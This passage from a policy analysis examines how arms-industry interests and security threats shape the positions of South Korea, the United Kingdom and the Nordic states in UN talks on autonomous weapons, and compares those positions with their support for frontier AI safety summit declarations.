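The American alliance pushes South Korea in the same direction, but less strongly than one might expect. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in the country, and an American general would command the two countries' combined forces in a war. That command would be harder to run if the two countries had different rules on autonomous weapons. Yet in November 2025 South Korea voted for the autonomous weapons resolution and sponsored the military AI resolution, both of which the United States opposed. It abstained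 on the two paragraphs about negotiations, which the United States voted against. South Korea seems willing to disagree with the United States over principles but unwilling to go much further than it on binding rules.

### Whether the wording changed as sales grew

Most of South Korea's export boom took place between 2015 and 2026, so if export growth hardened the country's position, its statements from those years should show it. In 2015 Hanwha bought Samsung Techwin, which made the SGR-A1 and later became Hanwha Aerospace.

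That year, according to a later Human Rights Watch survey of national positions, South Korea told CCW parties that it was wary of fully autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, because they might malfunction and leave nobody accountable. It also said that the talks should not hamper research on civilian robots. In 2023, after the large Polish orders, it was one of seven states that proposed draft articles based on existing law. The articles would have prohibited weapons that cannot comply with that law and limited the use of others. South Korea was cautious in both years, and its arms sales had risen sharply in between.

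South Korea's papers to the 2024 and 2025 annual meetings of CCW parties allow a closer comparison, because they have the same purpose and share whole sentences.

| Subject | Republic of Korea's *Working Paper* (2024) | Republic of Korea, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The chair's draft | Calls it "highly valuable and constructive" | Thanks the chair but leaves out the draft |
| Next step | Continue work on the text | Build consensus, without a hasty "one-sided conclusion" |
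| Talks outside the CCW | Hopes the New York meeting will help the expert group | Wants future discussions to stay in the CCW |
| Exports and companies | No mention | No mention |

South Korea's tone cooled within a year, and the cooler paper came in the same month as the abstentions. But the timing does not fit the growth in sales very well. New export contracts peaked at about $17 billion in 2022, when the Polish orders came in, and were little more than half that in 2024. South Korea praised the chair's draft two years after the peak.

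Events in 2025 offer better explanations. The First Committee's resolution mentioned future negotiations for the first time, the expert group was entering the last year of its mandate, and the United States had turned against the process. South Korea also had a new president, Lee, from June 2025, but his party is generally keener on talks with the North than its rival, so a harder line on arms control is a little surprising.

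One change in South Korea's position suggests industry influence. In 2015 the country worried that the talks might hold back civilian robots, and in 2025 it worried that rules might hold back innovation in military AI, as one would expect now that it sells far more weapons. The evidence is thin, because the 2025 submission answered a question about military AI and left out autonomous weapons. The army also shrank while exports grew, so commercial interest and military need would both have pushed the wording in this direction.

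## The United Kingdom

Britain is the world's seventh-largest arms exporter and has no hostile neighbour. For about a decade its diplomats argued that existing law was enough to govern autonomous weapons. Britain did not join the 42-state call for negotiations in September 2025, then in November 2026 accepted two years of work on an instrument that may or may not be binding. Over the same period ministers made drones and autonomy part of their plan for economic growth. If arms makers' interests decided the British position, that position should have hardened as the plan grew.

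### Years of relying on existing law

In its 2011 doctrine, the Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". No existing weapon met that definition. In an early paper, Article 36 called the doctrine confused but welcomed the government's promise to Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control.

That high bar let Britain reject autonomous weapons while also opposing a ban on them. In 2015 the Foreign Office told The Guardian that it saw no need for a ban because humanitarian law "already provides sufficient regulation for this area". In January 2019 Amnesty International UK quoted the government's objection that a ban would "prejudice legitimate technological advances". This is the closest any official British phrase comes to an industrial argument, but an air force that wanted better drones could have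 made the same objection.

A House of Lords committee on AI urged the government in 2018 to bring its definition into line with other countries'. Army Technology reported that the committee feared Britain could otherwise find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". The ministry replied that it had no plans to change the definition.

British diplomats became more active in 2022, when they endorsed a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly. Article 36 (2023) urged them to follow it up there and elsewhere. In March 2023 Britain co-sponsored the draft articles based on existing law, and in May it joined 51 other states in a statement acknowledging that humanitarian law already prohibits some of these weapons. Neither the draft articles nor the May statement required Britain to accept a rule it didn't already recognise.

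### The Lords inquiry

By 2023 the ministry had no working definition. A second Lords committee, set up to examine AI in weapons, published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December that year. In its UK Parliament announcement, *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, the committee said the government must win public confidence and give Parliament a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons.

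The committee's main complaint was that without a definition of autonomous weapon systems, the government could not make meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks. Other states had found flexible definitions, and the committee saw no good reason why Britain could not. It proposed defining a "fully" autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator, and a "partially" autonomous system as one with some decision-making ability in those functions.

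In February 2024, ministers refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) accepted that definitions help discussion, but ministers worried that others would treat a British definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. They called this "a threat to UK Defence interests", and at the worst possible time because of Russia's war in Ukraine. Britain's lack of a definition was therefore partly a way of resisting a treaty.

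They also objected to judging a weapon by what it can do. They wrote that a system that never behaved autonomously in practice could still be banned because of its "underlying system potential".

Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, has a radar that can compare what it detects with stored patterns of armoured vehicles, so a pilot can fire it towards an area and leave it to find a tank. The Royal Air Force wanted more control in Afghanistan, and the manufacturer, MBDA, added a laser seeker that lets the crew mark the exact target. Under the committee's wording, Brimstone would probably count as fully autonomous even if crews only ever used the laser. BAE Systems owns 37.5 per cent of MBDA, which has sold the missile to Saudi Arabia. Ministers did not name Brimstone, and their objection to the wording would protect the air force's missile and MBDA's exports equally well.

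The rest of their reasoning was military. Their priority was "to maximise our military capability in the face of growing threats". They predicted that adversaries would use international law to constrain legitimate research while pursuing unsafe weapons themselves. Jobs and exports played no part in this argument. That favours the threat view, but the defence secretary presented the reply, and a defence ministry would naturally put the military case first.

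The committee had also called for swift agreement on an effective international instrument to prohibit systems that could not comply with humanitarian law. Ministers answered that the law already prohibited such systems. They agreed to train operators properly and to publish the minutes of the ministry's AI ethics panel. In November 2024 the ministry issued internal rules on dependable AI. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) noted that ministers had rejected the Lords' more substantial challenges, including on definitions.

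Peers debated the reply on 19 April 2024. Lord Browne, who as defence secretary had given up Britain's "dumb" cluster munitions in 2007, compared regulating weapons without defining them to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret. He said that in policy, complexity "should not be a refuge but a rebuke" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024)). Another speaker asked the government to explain how new international law would threaten British defence interests. However, Computer Weekly reported that some peers wanted less restraint so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

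A month later the government sent the UN its description of the "fully autonomous" weapons it would not develop. The description is based on whether people stay involved and responsible, so it avoids the capability test that ministers had rejected in February.

### From Starmer's speech to the 2026 mandate

Labour came to power in July 2024. In September, the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the UN General Assembly that armies were using AI "without agreed rules" and that Britain would lead again. A month later, asked whether the government supported a treaty, a defence minister said Britain was working to fulfil the Geneva expert group's mandate.

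In May 2025 Britain helped lead a joint statement by 21 states that praised the Geneva process. Article 36 says the statement's real purpose was to stop states from discussing the subject outside Geneva. Four months later Britain did not join the 42 states that called the Geneva draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

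Britain then took three slightly different positions within one month. In early November 2025 it voted for the First Committee's resolution, including the two paragraphs about negotiations on which South Korea abstained. On 13 November the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty was asked whether his department supported negotiations for a treaty in 2027. He did not say yes or no, but called the CCW the appropriate forum and supported the existing mandate (Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025)). UK Government's *General exchange of views* (2025), a working paper dated 21 November, praised a "significant step change" in the talks and described the chair's draft as the basis for "further discussions and deliberations".

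Britain has no general objection to binding rules on weapons. In the same paper, the diplomats promised to keep urging other states to join the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and noted that Britain had ratified the CCW protocol on explosive remnants of war in November 2024. But they avoided committing Britain in advance to a binding rule on autonomy.

The expert group's September 2026 report is the clearest sign that Britain's position has moved. The report's definition is based on what a system can do, a test that ministers had called unacceptable two and a half years earlier, but Britain did not block it. Because the report is not binding, this was a smaller concession than adopting the definition at home would be, but it gave treaty supporters the kind of starting point that ministers had feared.

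In October Britain did not join the 50-state call for a strict negotiating mandate, but it was not among the five states that voted against the First Committee's resolution on 29 October. Two weeks later Edwards (2026), in *The UK must back global bans on AI weapons*, reported a rumour that the government of Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, would join the United States, Russia and Israel in lobbying against controls at the Review Conference. Edwards cited a social media post as evidence. In Løvold's account of the conference's last hours, Russia raised the objections.

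Any party could have blocked the new mandate, so Britain's acceptance is a real change from 2024, when ministers considered even a definition dangerous. But accepting the mandate was also the least a state could do without siding with Russia.

### Two explanations from the critics

Richard Moyes of Article 36 criticised Britain's absence from the September 2025 statement. He wrote that because the government says Geneva is the right place for these talks, it should have backed progress there. He contrasted its silence in Geneva with its willingness to lead a joint statement that he said would stifle discussion in New York. He added that joining the September statement was "a very low level of ask".

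Moyes blamed a lack of political direction, not arms companies, and said it left policy to "the knee-jerk anxiety of its bureaucracy". Britain behaved similarly over cluster munitions, which officials defended until a prime minister overruled them. If Moyes is right, Starmer's speech changed little because nobody in Downing Street followed it up.

The government's case depends on which states an agreement would bind. Doughty said that an inclusive, expert, consensus-based forum would reach conclusions with "the most meaningful impact". That is a fair argument against moving the talks to New York, where Russia could ignore the result, but a poor one against the 42-state statement, whose signatories also wanted to negotiate inside the CCW. A better defence would be that the group still had a year of its mandate left and Britain wanted to settle the text first, although France and Germany signed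 the statement with the same year remaining.

Edwards and Nathan Akehurst blame industry. They describe "war-tech profiteers" who encourage governments to escalate, and see the spread of military data systems as one way Britain hopes to gain an economic edge. They also argue that little evidence shows military or digital expansion creates more jobs. Their article is better evidence that companies benefit from government policy than that they caused it, because it does not identify a request from any firm about the UN talks.

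Both sets of critics can point to public opinion. Løvold reports that 94 per cent of Britons questioned in a survey published in October 2026 favoured an international treaty to control AI weapons, and Edwards reports that 90 per cent wanted Britain to lead on global regulation. The poll carries the names of the survey company Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for such a treaty. The institute published the results and almost certainly paid for the work.

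Sponsorship doesn't make the result false, but "control" is a mild word. People who want the army to have these weapons and people who want a ban can both support a treaty that controls them. An earlier Ipsos poll for the Stop Killer Robots campaign found that 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries opposed developing the weapons at all.

The October poll does little to explain government policy, because support was similarly strong in France and Germany, which took a different position from Britain. The Ministry of Defence told the Lords in 2024 that it did not usually consult or poll the public, so British officials may have known little about what voters thought.

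### The industrial timeline

The government's plans for drones and autonomy grew quickly over the same period.

| Date | Britain in the talks | Industry and spending |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Refuses to define autonomous weapons | Defence Drone Strategy promises £4.5 billion over ten years |
| May to July 2025 | Helps to lead the statement in favour of Geneva | Strategic Defence Review sets aside more than £4 billion for autonomous systems within one Parliament; the German startup Stark announces a factory in Swindon |
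| September 2025 | Stays out of the 42-state call | Defence Industrial Strategy promises £250 million for regional "growth deals" |
| Late 2025 | Votes for a text that mentions future negotiation | Helsing opens a factory in Plymouth |
| Autumn 2026 | Stays out of the 50-state call, then accepts the new mandate | The manufacturer Isembard is setting up a large factory in Southwark, London, that will make parts for Anduril and other firms |

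If the two spending figures cover the same things, the yearly rate almost doubled between the first and the second. The reviewers also wanted to change the army so that crewed vehicles would provide about a fifth of its striking power, reusable drones two-fifths, and shells, missiles and one-way attack drones the rest.

Ministers openly tied this to the economy. They subtitled the industrial strategy *Making Defence an Engine for Growth* and chose Plymouth as a national centre for marine autonomy, making that technology the basis of the city's economic plan. In 2025 they also moved the job of promoting arms exports from the trade department to the Ministry of Defence, so the ministry that answered the Lords on autonomous weapons now also helps companies sell them, as Israel's defence ministry does.

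Companies have long had access to British ministers. Robin Cook, foreign secretary until 2001, wrote that the chairman of BAE seemed to have "the key to the garden door to Number 10". Britain's statutory lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so BAE's own staff don't appear on it. Ministers publish lists of their meetings, but these usually describe the subject in a few words, so a reader could seldom tell whether a meeting had covered a definition in a UN text.

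### Whether the dates support the industry view

Britain published the industrial strategy on 8 September 2025, three days after the 42 states made their statement. Despite the close timing, the strategy at most gave British officials another reason not to support a treaty. They had already avoided supporting one for more than ten years, under governments with much smaller plans for drones, so the strategy can't have created their reluctance.

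Over the longer period, the timing counts against industry interests as the sole explanation for Britain's position. Funding for autonomy rose, startups opened factories and the ministry took charge of exports, while Britain went from refusing to define these weapons to accepting a text that defines them. The timing also counts against threat as the sole explanation. The Strategic Defence Review called Russia "an immediate and pressing threat" and told the armed forces to prepare for war, which on its own should have made the government less willing to discuss limits.

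What the factories make also matters. Helsing's Plymouth plant makes unarmed underwater gliders that listen for submarines, and the Portuguese company Tekever, which promised £400 million of British investment in 2025, is known mainly for surveillance drones. A treaty on weapons that choose their own targets would hardly affect either business. Stark, which makes a strike drone, has more to lose, as does Anduril, whose loitering munitions Britain bought for Ukraine in March 2025 for nearly £30 million. But Helsing and Stark are German, and Germany joined the calls for negotiations while ordering drones from both. This suggests that such firms cannot hold a government back, since their influence should have shown first in their home country.

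BAE's largest recent foreign orders are also for crewed ships and aircraft. Norway chose British frigates worth about £10 billion at the end of August 2025, and Turkey agreed in October to buy 20 Typhoon fighters for up to £8 billion. Norway signed the 42-state statement within a week of choosing the frigates, so one of the British industry's best customers wants the rules that Britain was hesitating to negotiate.

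The softening of Britain's position since 2024 is weak evidence against industry's influence, because it did not harm British companies. The new mandate obliges nobody to sign a treaty, and Russia or the United States can still block one. A government that wanted to protect Brimstone and Stark's drones could accept the mandate, earn some credit and argue over the definition later. The change is equally weak evidence against the influence of military planners, who also gave up nothing.

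Britain's position may also have changed less than it appears. France and Germany moved from calling for negotiations in 2025 to asking for a strict mandate in 2026, and Britain ended each year a step behind them, having moved roughly as far as the whole conference did. On this reading, Britain has fairly consistently joined whatever nearly everyone would accept and stopped short of any commitment that would bind British forces before Russia's. Its vote with France in December 2025 against the resolution on AI in nuclear command systems fits that pattern.

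Staying close to France and Germany is valuable to Britain in itself. Since leaving the European Union, it has signed a defence agreement with Germany in October 2024 and a security partnership with the EU in May 2025. NATO membership was no obstacle to joining them in Geneva, since 16 of the 42 states on Article 36's list belong to the alliance. Foreign ministry officials might reasonably see a shared position on autonomous weapons as an easy way to show that Britain is a dependable European partner.

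Companies have a stake in that partnership too. British arms makers wanted full access to the EU's €150 billion defence loan fund, but talks on British entry failed in November 2025 over the price. If most EU governments joined a treaty, British firms hoping to supply their armies would have to build weapons that complied, even if Britain had not signed. For those sales, the firms would be better off if British diplomats had helped negotiate the definition.

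## The Nordic states

Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden have similar political systems and cooperate closely at the UN. All five belong to NATO and treat Russia as the main danger, but their arms industries differ greatly. Sweden builds fighter aircraft and submarines, Norway exports missiles, and Finland and Denmark have smaller firms. Iceland has no arms industry and no army. If arms industries determined national positions, Sweden or Norway should be the most reluctant to limit autonomous weapons and Iceland the most willing.

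In 2025 all five Nordic states voted for the First Committee's resolution and joined the September call for negotiations. They differ mainly in how much of the drafting they do.

| Country | Main arms makers | Two-tier paper, 2022 | "Human element" paper, 2025 | Call for negotiations, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Saab, BAE Systems Bofors | Co-author | Co-author | Joined |
| Norway | Kongsberg, Nammo | Co-author | Co-author | Joined, and helped submit the written version |
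| Finland | Patria | Co-author | Co-author | Joined |
| Denmark | Terma | No | Co-author | Joined |
| Iceland | None | No | No | Joined |

The Nordic countries with larger defence industries have written more of the proposals on AI arms control. They may want to shape the rules their firms will have to follow, but they also have armies, military lawyers and bigger delegations, while Iceland has few people to send.

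### Norway in front, the others close behind

Norway has been the most active Nordic state. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) repeated the September call in a paper for the November 2025 meeting of CCW parties, adding that states could settle any remaining differences during the negotiations. Ireland told the September 2026 preparatory meeting that Norway had also helped coordinate that month's 47-state statement.

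Norway was the only Nordic country to speak when that meeting discussed autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations transcript. It asked for a mandate to negotiate an instrument and said that a legally binding one should be "an aim" of the talks, alongside practical guidelines. It also suggested separate meetings of technical experts, like those the parties held when they negotiated rules on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s. In October it asked the First Committee for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", Løvold reports.

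This position is firmer than Britain's, but other countries went further. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists the seven countries that led the push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. None is Nordic or a large arms exporter, though Belgium and Brazil have sizeable arms firms.

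The Nordic states have also stayed out of the group that prefers to restate existing law. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists two competing sets of papers. Eleven European states, including Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, wrote about the "human element", meaning the judgement and control that people should keep. Another eleven states, including the United States, Britain, South Korea, Poland and the three Baltic states, proposed draft articles based on humanitarian law.

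Finland and Estonia, which had written a joint paper on how to categorise these weapons in 2018, were by then in different groups.

### Sweden's and Norway's exports

On SIPRI's measure, Sweden and Norway each supply roughly 1 per cent of the world's major arms exports, or a little less, and neither is in the top ten. Norway's exports per head are well above Britain's, and Sweden's are probably higher than Britain's too. Britain, with about 68 million people, had 3.6 per cent of the world total in 2020–24. Norway, with 5.6 million, would match that per head with a share of about 0.3 per cent, and Sweden, with 10.6 million, would need about 0.6 per cent. Finland and Denmark export much less.

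Saab, the largest Nordic arms company, makes the Gripen fighter, submarines, radars and anti-tank weapons. It had sales of about 64 billion kronor (some 6 billion dollars) in 2024, and its largest shareholder is the Wallenberg family's investment company. Kongsberg's best-known exports are the anti-ship Naval Strike Missile and the NASAMS air defence system, developed with the American company Raytheon. Patria, in Finland, mainly sells armoured vehicles. Terma, in Denmark, makes radars, equipment that protects aircraft from missiles, and parts for the American F-35 fighter.

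The Nordic defence industries are linked by cross-border ownership. Kongsberg owns 49.9 per cent of Patria, and the Finnish state owns the rest. Patria and the Norwegian state each own half of Nammo, which makes ammunition and rocket motors. Through Kongsberg, the Norwegian government has a financial interest in Finland's main arms maker, so Norway and Finland are less independent as test cases than they first appear.

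Saab is the furthest along with autonomy. In 2023 it bought 5 per cent of Helsing, and in May and June 2025 the two companies tested Helsing's AI software in mock long-range air combat, where it flew a Gripen and cued the pilot to fire. Sweden's defence minister, Pål Jonson, had announced in January that Saab was also developing software to let soldiers control up to 100 drones at once. Kongsberg's autonomous underwater vehicles, which survey the seabed and hunt for mines, carry no weapons.

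### Two tiers of rules

Several Nordic governments support what diplomats call the two-tier approach. In an August 2022 working paper, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) set it out in two commitments:

- States would outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". They would not develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use them.
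- States would regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. They could develop, buy and use these only if people kept appropriate control over them and remained accountable for what they did.

Under the second commitment, governments would review each weapon's legality and test its reliability. Commanders would limit its targets, area and time of operation, and these limits could vary with the situation. Operators would have to understand the weapon well enough to predict its behaviour beforehand and explain it afterwards. A human would have to approve any substantial change to the mission.

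SIPRI reported that by the end of 2022 most states accepted the two-tier approach as one possible way forward, and Creutz notes that China accepts it in principle. Support for the approach is therefore weak evidence that a government wants strict rules. It doesn't commit a government to a treaty either, since states could write both tiers into a political declaration.

How much the approach restricts depends on where states draw the line between the tiers. The seven states that wrote the 2022 paper drew it where it was easy to accept, because hardly any army would buy a weapon that no commander was responsible for. The ICRC would ban more, including unpredictable systems and those that target people. Article 36 also wants a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons and noted in 2025 that the chair's draft lacked one.

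### Whether Nordic products would stay legal

The BONUS artillery shell, which is exempt from the ban on cluster munitions, is one of the hardest Nordic products to fit into these rules. BAE Systems Bofors makes it in Karlskoga, Sweden, with a French partner. A crew fires the shell towards an area where it expects armoured vehicles. The shell releases two submunitions, which spin slowly towards the ground as their sensors scan it, and each fires at a vehicle if it detects one. Nobody approves the particular vehicle or can call off the attack once the crew has fired.

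BONUS probably meets the definition in the expert group's report. The two-tier approach would still leave it legal because a commander chooses the area, the search lasts seconds, and the shell is designed to attack armoured vehicles. The 2022 paper proposes that operators be able to deactivate a weapon "unless technically not feasible", an exception that would cover an artillery shell. The exception would be very useful to a firm that makes shells, but an army that had bought them would want it just as much.

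The Naval Strike Missile is a similar case. Sailors give it a target and a route. Near the end of its flight, a heat-sensing camera compares the ships in view with stored images, and the missile picks out its target. The missile would be outside the definition if the sailors have chosen a specific ship, because it is then only finding a target that people selected, but it meets the definition if they have named only a type of ship in an area. Either way, it would fall into the regulated tier at worst, since it makes a single attack on a warship at sea.

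Saab's drone software is harder to judge because it could connect many drones that do different jobs. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* warned that an early phrase in the draft, "an integrated combination", might cover only systems with every function in one physical unit. The rules might then not have covered a swarm in which one drone finds a target and another attacks it. The later wording, "functionally integrated combination", should cover such a swarm if the drones are closely linked. Saab could probably still sell the software if a soldier approved each attack or set tight limits on it.

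The Gripen that Helsing's software flew is easier to classify. The pilot decided whether to fire, so the aircraft did not select and engage targets by itself. Patria's vehicles have crews. Terma's radars are not weapons, although a radar could count as part of one if a customer connected it to a gun that fires automatically.

The 2022 paper also leaves out exports. Its commitments cover developing, producing, acquiring and using weapons but, unlike the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, not transferring them. This matters little for the banned tier, because a country that cannot produce a weapon has none of its own to sell. For the regulated tier, the rules would not require Sweden to check how a foreign army used a BONUS shell, although its export licensing law might still lead it to ask.

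The rules would require the firms to document testing, help governments with legal reviews and explain how their software reaches its decisions. Saab and Kongsberg already do much of this for their customers.

### The Norwegian pension fund

Norway also limits its involvement with weapons makers as an investor. Its Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil and gas revenue, is worth around two trillion dollars. Since the 2000s the fund's ethical guidelines have barred it from owning shares in makers of weapons that "violate fundamental humanitarian principles" in normal use. The guidelines list biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, landmines, cluster munitions, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. An independent Council on Ethics examines companies and recommends exclusions, and since 2015 the central bank, which manages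 the fund, has made the decisions.

The list does not include autonomous weapons. In 2020 a government-appointed committee chaired by the law professor Ola Mestad recommended adding lethal autonomous weapons, but the revised guidelines of 2021 did not name them. States had not yet agreed on a definition that the council could apply to a company. The fund has excluded makers of drones and other advanced weapons for other reasons. It sold its shares in Israel's Elbit Systems in 2009 because of the company's work on the West Bank barrier, and it excluded BAE Systems in 2018 over nuclear weapons.

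In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund while a committee reviewed the system, with a report due in October 2026. The fund had recently dropped the American company Caterpillar over the use of its bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank, which angered the US government. Ministers also feared that the rules might force the fund to sell its stakes in American technology companies that supply Israel, which make up a large part of the world's stock market. The suspension was therefore meant to address a problem with the fund's investments, and protecting Norway's own arms industry played no obvious part.

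The Norwegian government's largest fund invests only outside Norway, so its guidelines cannot make it sell Kongsberg shares, and a rule against autonomous weapons would have affected foreign companies first. A smaller state pension fund invests at home and is one of Kongsberg's main shareholders. Norway's strictness as an investor is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept a loss for its own manufacturer. The exclusions have not constrained the government's purchases either. In 2025 it chose frigates from BAE, whose shares the largest fund had excluded.

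### Sweden's argument about Saab

Swedish law bans arms exports unless the government's inspectorate grants a permit. Under the official guidelines, an export should meet a need of Sweden's armed forces or be desirable for security reasons, and it must not conflict with Swedish foreign policy. The link between exports and national security is therefore part of the licensing system and predates Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

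Sweden stayed outside military alliances until 2024 and wanted to be able to build its own fighters. It buys too few aircraft to pay for a new design alone, so it relies on foreign customers, as Israel does. In October 2025, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and President Volodymyr Zelensky met in Linköping, where Saab builds the Gripen, and signed a letter of intent for Ukraine to buy 100 to 150 of the aircraft. A deal on that scale would support Ukraine and give Saab years of work.

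Critics of arms sales object mainly to the choice of customers. The Swedish Peace and Arbitration Society, a member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, has long opposed sales to undemocratic governments and countries at war. Thailand used Gripens to bomb Cambodian positions in July 2025 and ordered four more a month later.

Companies have not always won such arguments. In 2015 the Swedish government let a military cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia lapse after a dispute over human rights, although about 30 business leaders had published an open letter asking it to keep the agreement. Losing a customer, however, affects a company less than having to give up a type of weapon.

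It is hard to infer Sweden's position on autonomous weapons from this debate, which has hardly covered them. A treaty restricting how weapons choose targets would not determine whether Thailand or Ukraine could buy Gripens. Brazil, Saab's largest Gripen export customer so far, assembles some of the aircraft itself and is one of the leading advocates of a treaty. Kongsberg faces more of a conflict because the United States opposes binding rules and signed a contract in 2024 for Naval Strike Missiles worth up to about 900 million dollars. Norway has still been the most active Nordic supporter of negotiations.

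### After Finland and Sweden joined NATO

Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024, but their positions on autonomous weapons did not become more cautious. In 2022 they proposed what the rules might contain, and by November 2025 they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on a particular text.

The 2022 paper is an imperfect starting point because Finland and Sweden had applied to join NATO three months earlier, in May. Finland's 2019 government programme had gone further than the paper, aiming for a ban on developing and producing weapons based on artificial intelligence. Finland therefore became more cautious after 2019, but before it joined NATO.

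France, Germany and Norway, which were already NATO members, also moved from a two-tier approach to supporting negotiations. Finland and Sweden therefore changed position along with a group they had belonged to before they joined NATO. Denmark, a founding member of NATO, was absent from the 2022 paper but joined the 2025 one, so membership did not prevent this either.

Joining NATO affected Finland's and Sweden's positions on nuclear weapons. Both had abstained on the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but began voting against it in 2022. NATO relies on nuclear deterrence, so this was close to a condition of joining. They kept more freedom on other questions. In 2025 Finland and Sweden voted for a resolution on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East, along with Norway and Iceland, while Denmark and 19 other NATO members abstained, according to the UN General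 Assembly roll call.

Joining NATO probably made so little difference because the alliance has no common position on an autonomous weapons treaty. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had a larger effect, as Finland's withdrawal from the landmine ban shows. Finland judged that it needed mines immediately, whereas a protocol on autonomous weapons was years away and would probably allow most of what its army wanted to buy.

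### How much the exporters' interests explain

Sweden has the largest defence industry of the Nordic states but has been neither the most cautious nor the most active on AI arms control. Norway, which probably exports more arms per head, has done the most to promote negotiations. Iceland has no defence industry to protect and has signed the same call as the others. If industry shaped national positions, the pattern should be almost the reverse. Military threat explains the positions little better, since Finland and Norway border Russia and support negotiations, as Iceland does.

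The Nordic record fits the view that arms makers can accept rules. Sweden and Norway can back a treaty partly because its likely terms would still allow nearly everything that Saab, Bofors and Kongsberg sell. But a government may know that a rule would do its industry little harm and still support it for other reasons, and several Nordic choices are hard to explain as attempts to protect national firms.

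Reaching Critical Will reports that Norway and Sweden were among the states that saw no need for the word "lethal" in the definition of autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea wanted to keep it. Kongsberg's missiles are built to hit ships and aircraft, so a company worried about regulation would have wanted the narrower definition. Norway also regretted that the 2026 report left out certain safeguards, though each would have meant more work for Kongsberg.

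Norway's concern about weapons that target people is more ambiguous evidence of industry influence. Its delegate told the UN First Committee in 2024 that such systems "raise particular questions". A rule on these systems would not cover Kongsberg's missiles, but the ICRC has the same priority and no commercial interest in missiles.

Concern for reputation is at least as plausible a motive. Norway led the negotiations that banned cluster munitions, and its diplomats have worked for decades on treaties that protect civilians from particular weapons. Erickson found a similar motive behind support for the Arms Trade Treaty. Norway may be repeating a policy that has served it well, made easier by the exporters' lack of resistance.

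A proposal that the BONUS shell could not comply with would better test Sweden's position. If the 2027 talks considered a rule that an operator must be able to stop any attack until the moment of impact, with no exception for weapons where this is technically impossible, Sweden would have to choose between its support for strict human control and a shell that its army uses and its industry exports.

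## What this predicts for frontier AI safety agreements

Governments have made separate commitments on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. If a state's arms industry or its stance on autonomous weapons also shaped its attitude to AI limits in general, its record at these summits should reflect that.

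### What eight states signed

The table covers the four summit texts, a treaty and a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. Only the treaty creates legal duties. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. "EU" in the table means that the EU took part but the state did not do so under its own name.

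| State | Joined the 2025 call to negotiate on autonomous weapons | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | Council of Europe AI convention | Safety institute network at its launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | No | Yes | Yes | Not on early lists | Yes | Signed | No |
| South Korea | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes | Signed | Yes |
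| Denmark, Finland, Sweden | Yes | EU | EU | Yes | Yes | EU | EU |
| Norway | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Signed | No |
| Iceland | Yes | No | No | Not on early lists | Yes | Signed | No |

The Seoul column shows who joined the ministers' statement, which appears in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). South Korea and Britain also signed a shorter declaration by heads of government, but Israel did not. Counts of the Paris signatories range from about 60 to 64.

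The pattern at Bletchley and Seoul is the reverse of the one on autonomous weapons. Israel, South Korea and Britain stayed out of the 2025 call for negotiations but signed both summit texts. The five Nordic states joined the call, but none signed either text under its own name. This is probably because the hosts chose whom to invite and favoured countries with AI companies, large markets or regional weight. Those countries also tend to export arms. All of the ten largest arms exporters except Russia were at Bletchley. Of the 28 countries there, five (18 per cent) later withheld support from the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, compared with 8 per cent of all states that voted.

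The Paris column looks more like the record on autonomous weapons, because four of the five Nordic states signed and only one of the three large exporters did. But China, which abstained on the weapons resolution, also signed in Paris.

All eight states endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) initially counted 88 countries and organisations, and the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 90 countries and two organisations. That list includes all ten of the largest arms exporters, among them Russia, Israel and the United States, the three states that opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva. They gave up nothing by endorsing the declaration. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its longest commitments concern access to AI, skills and energy use.

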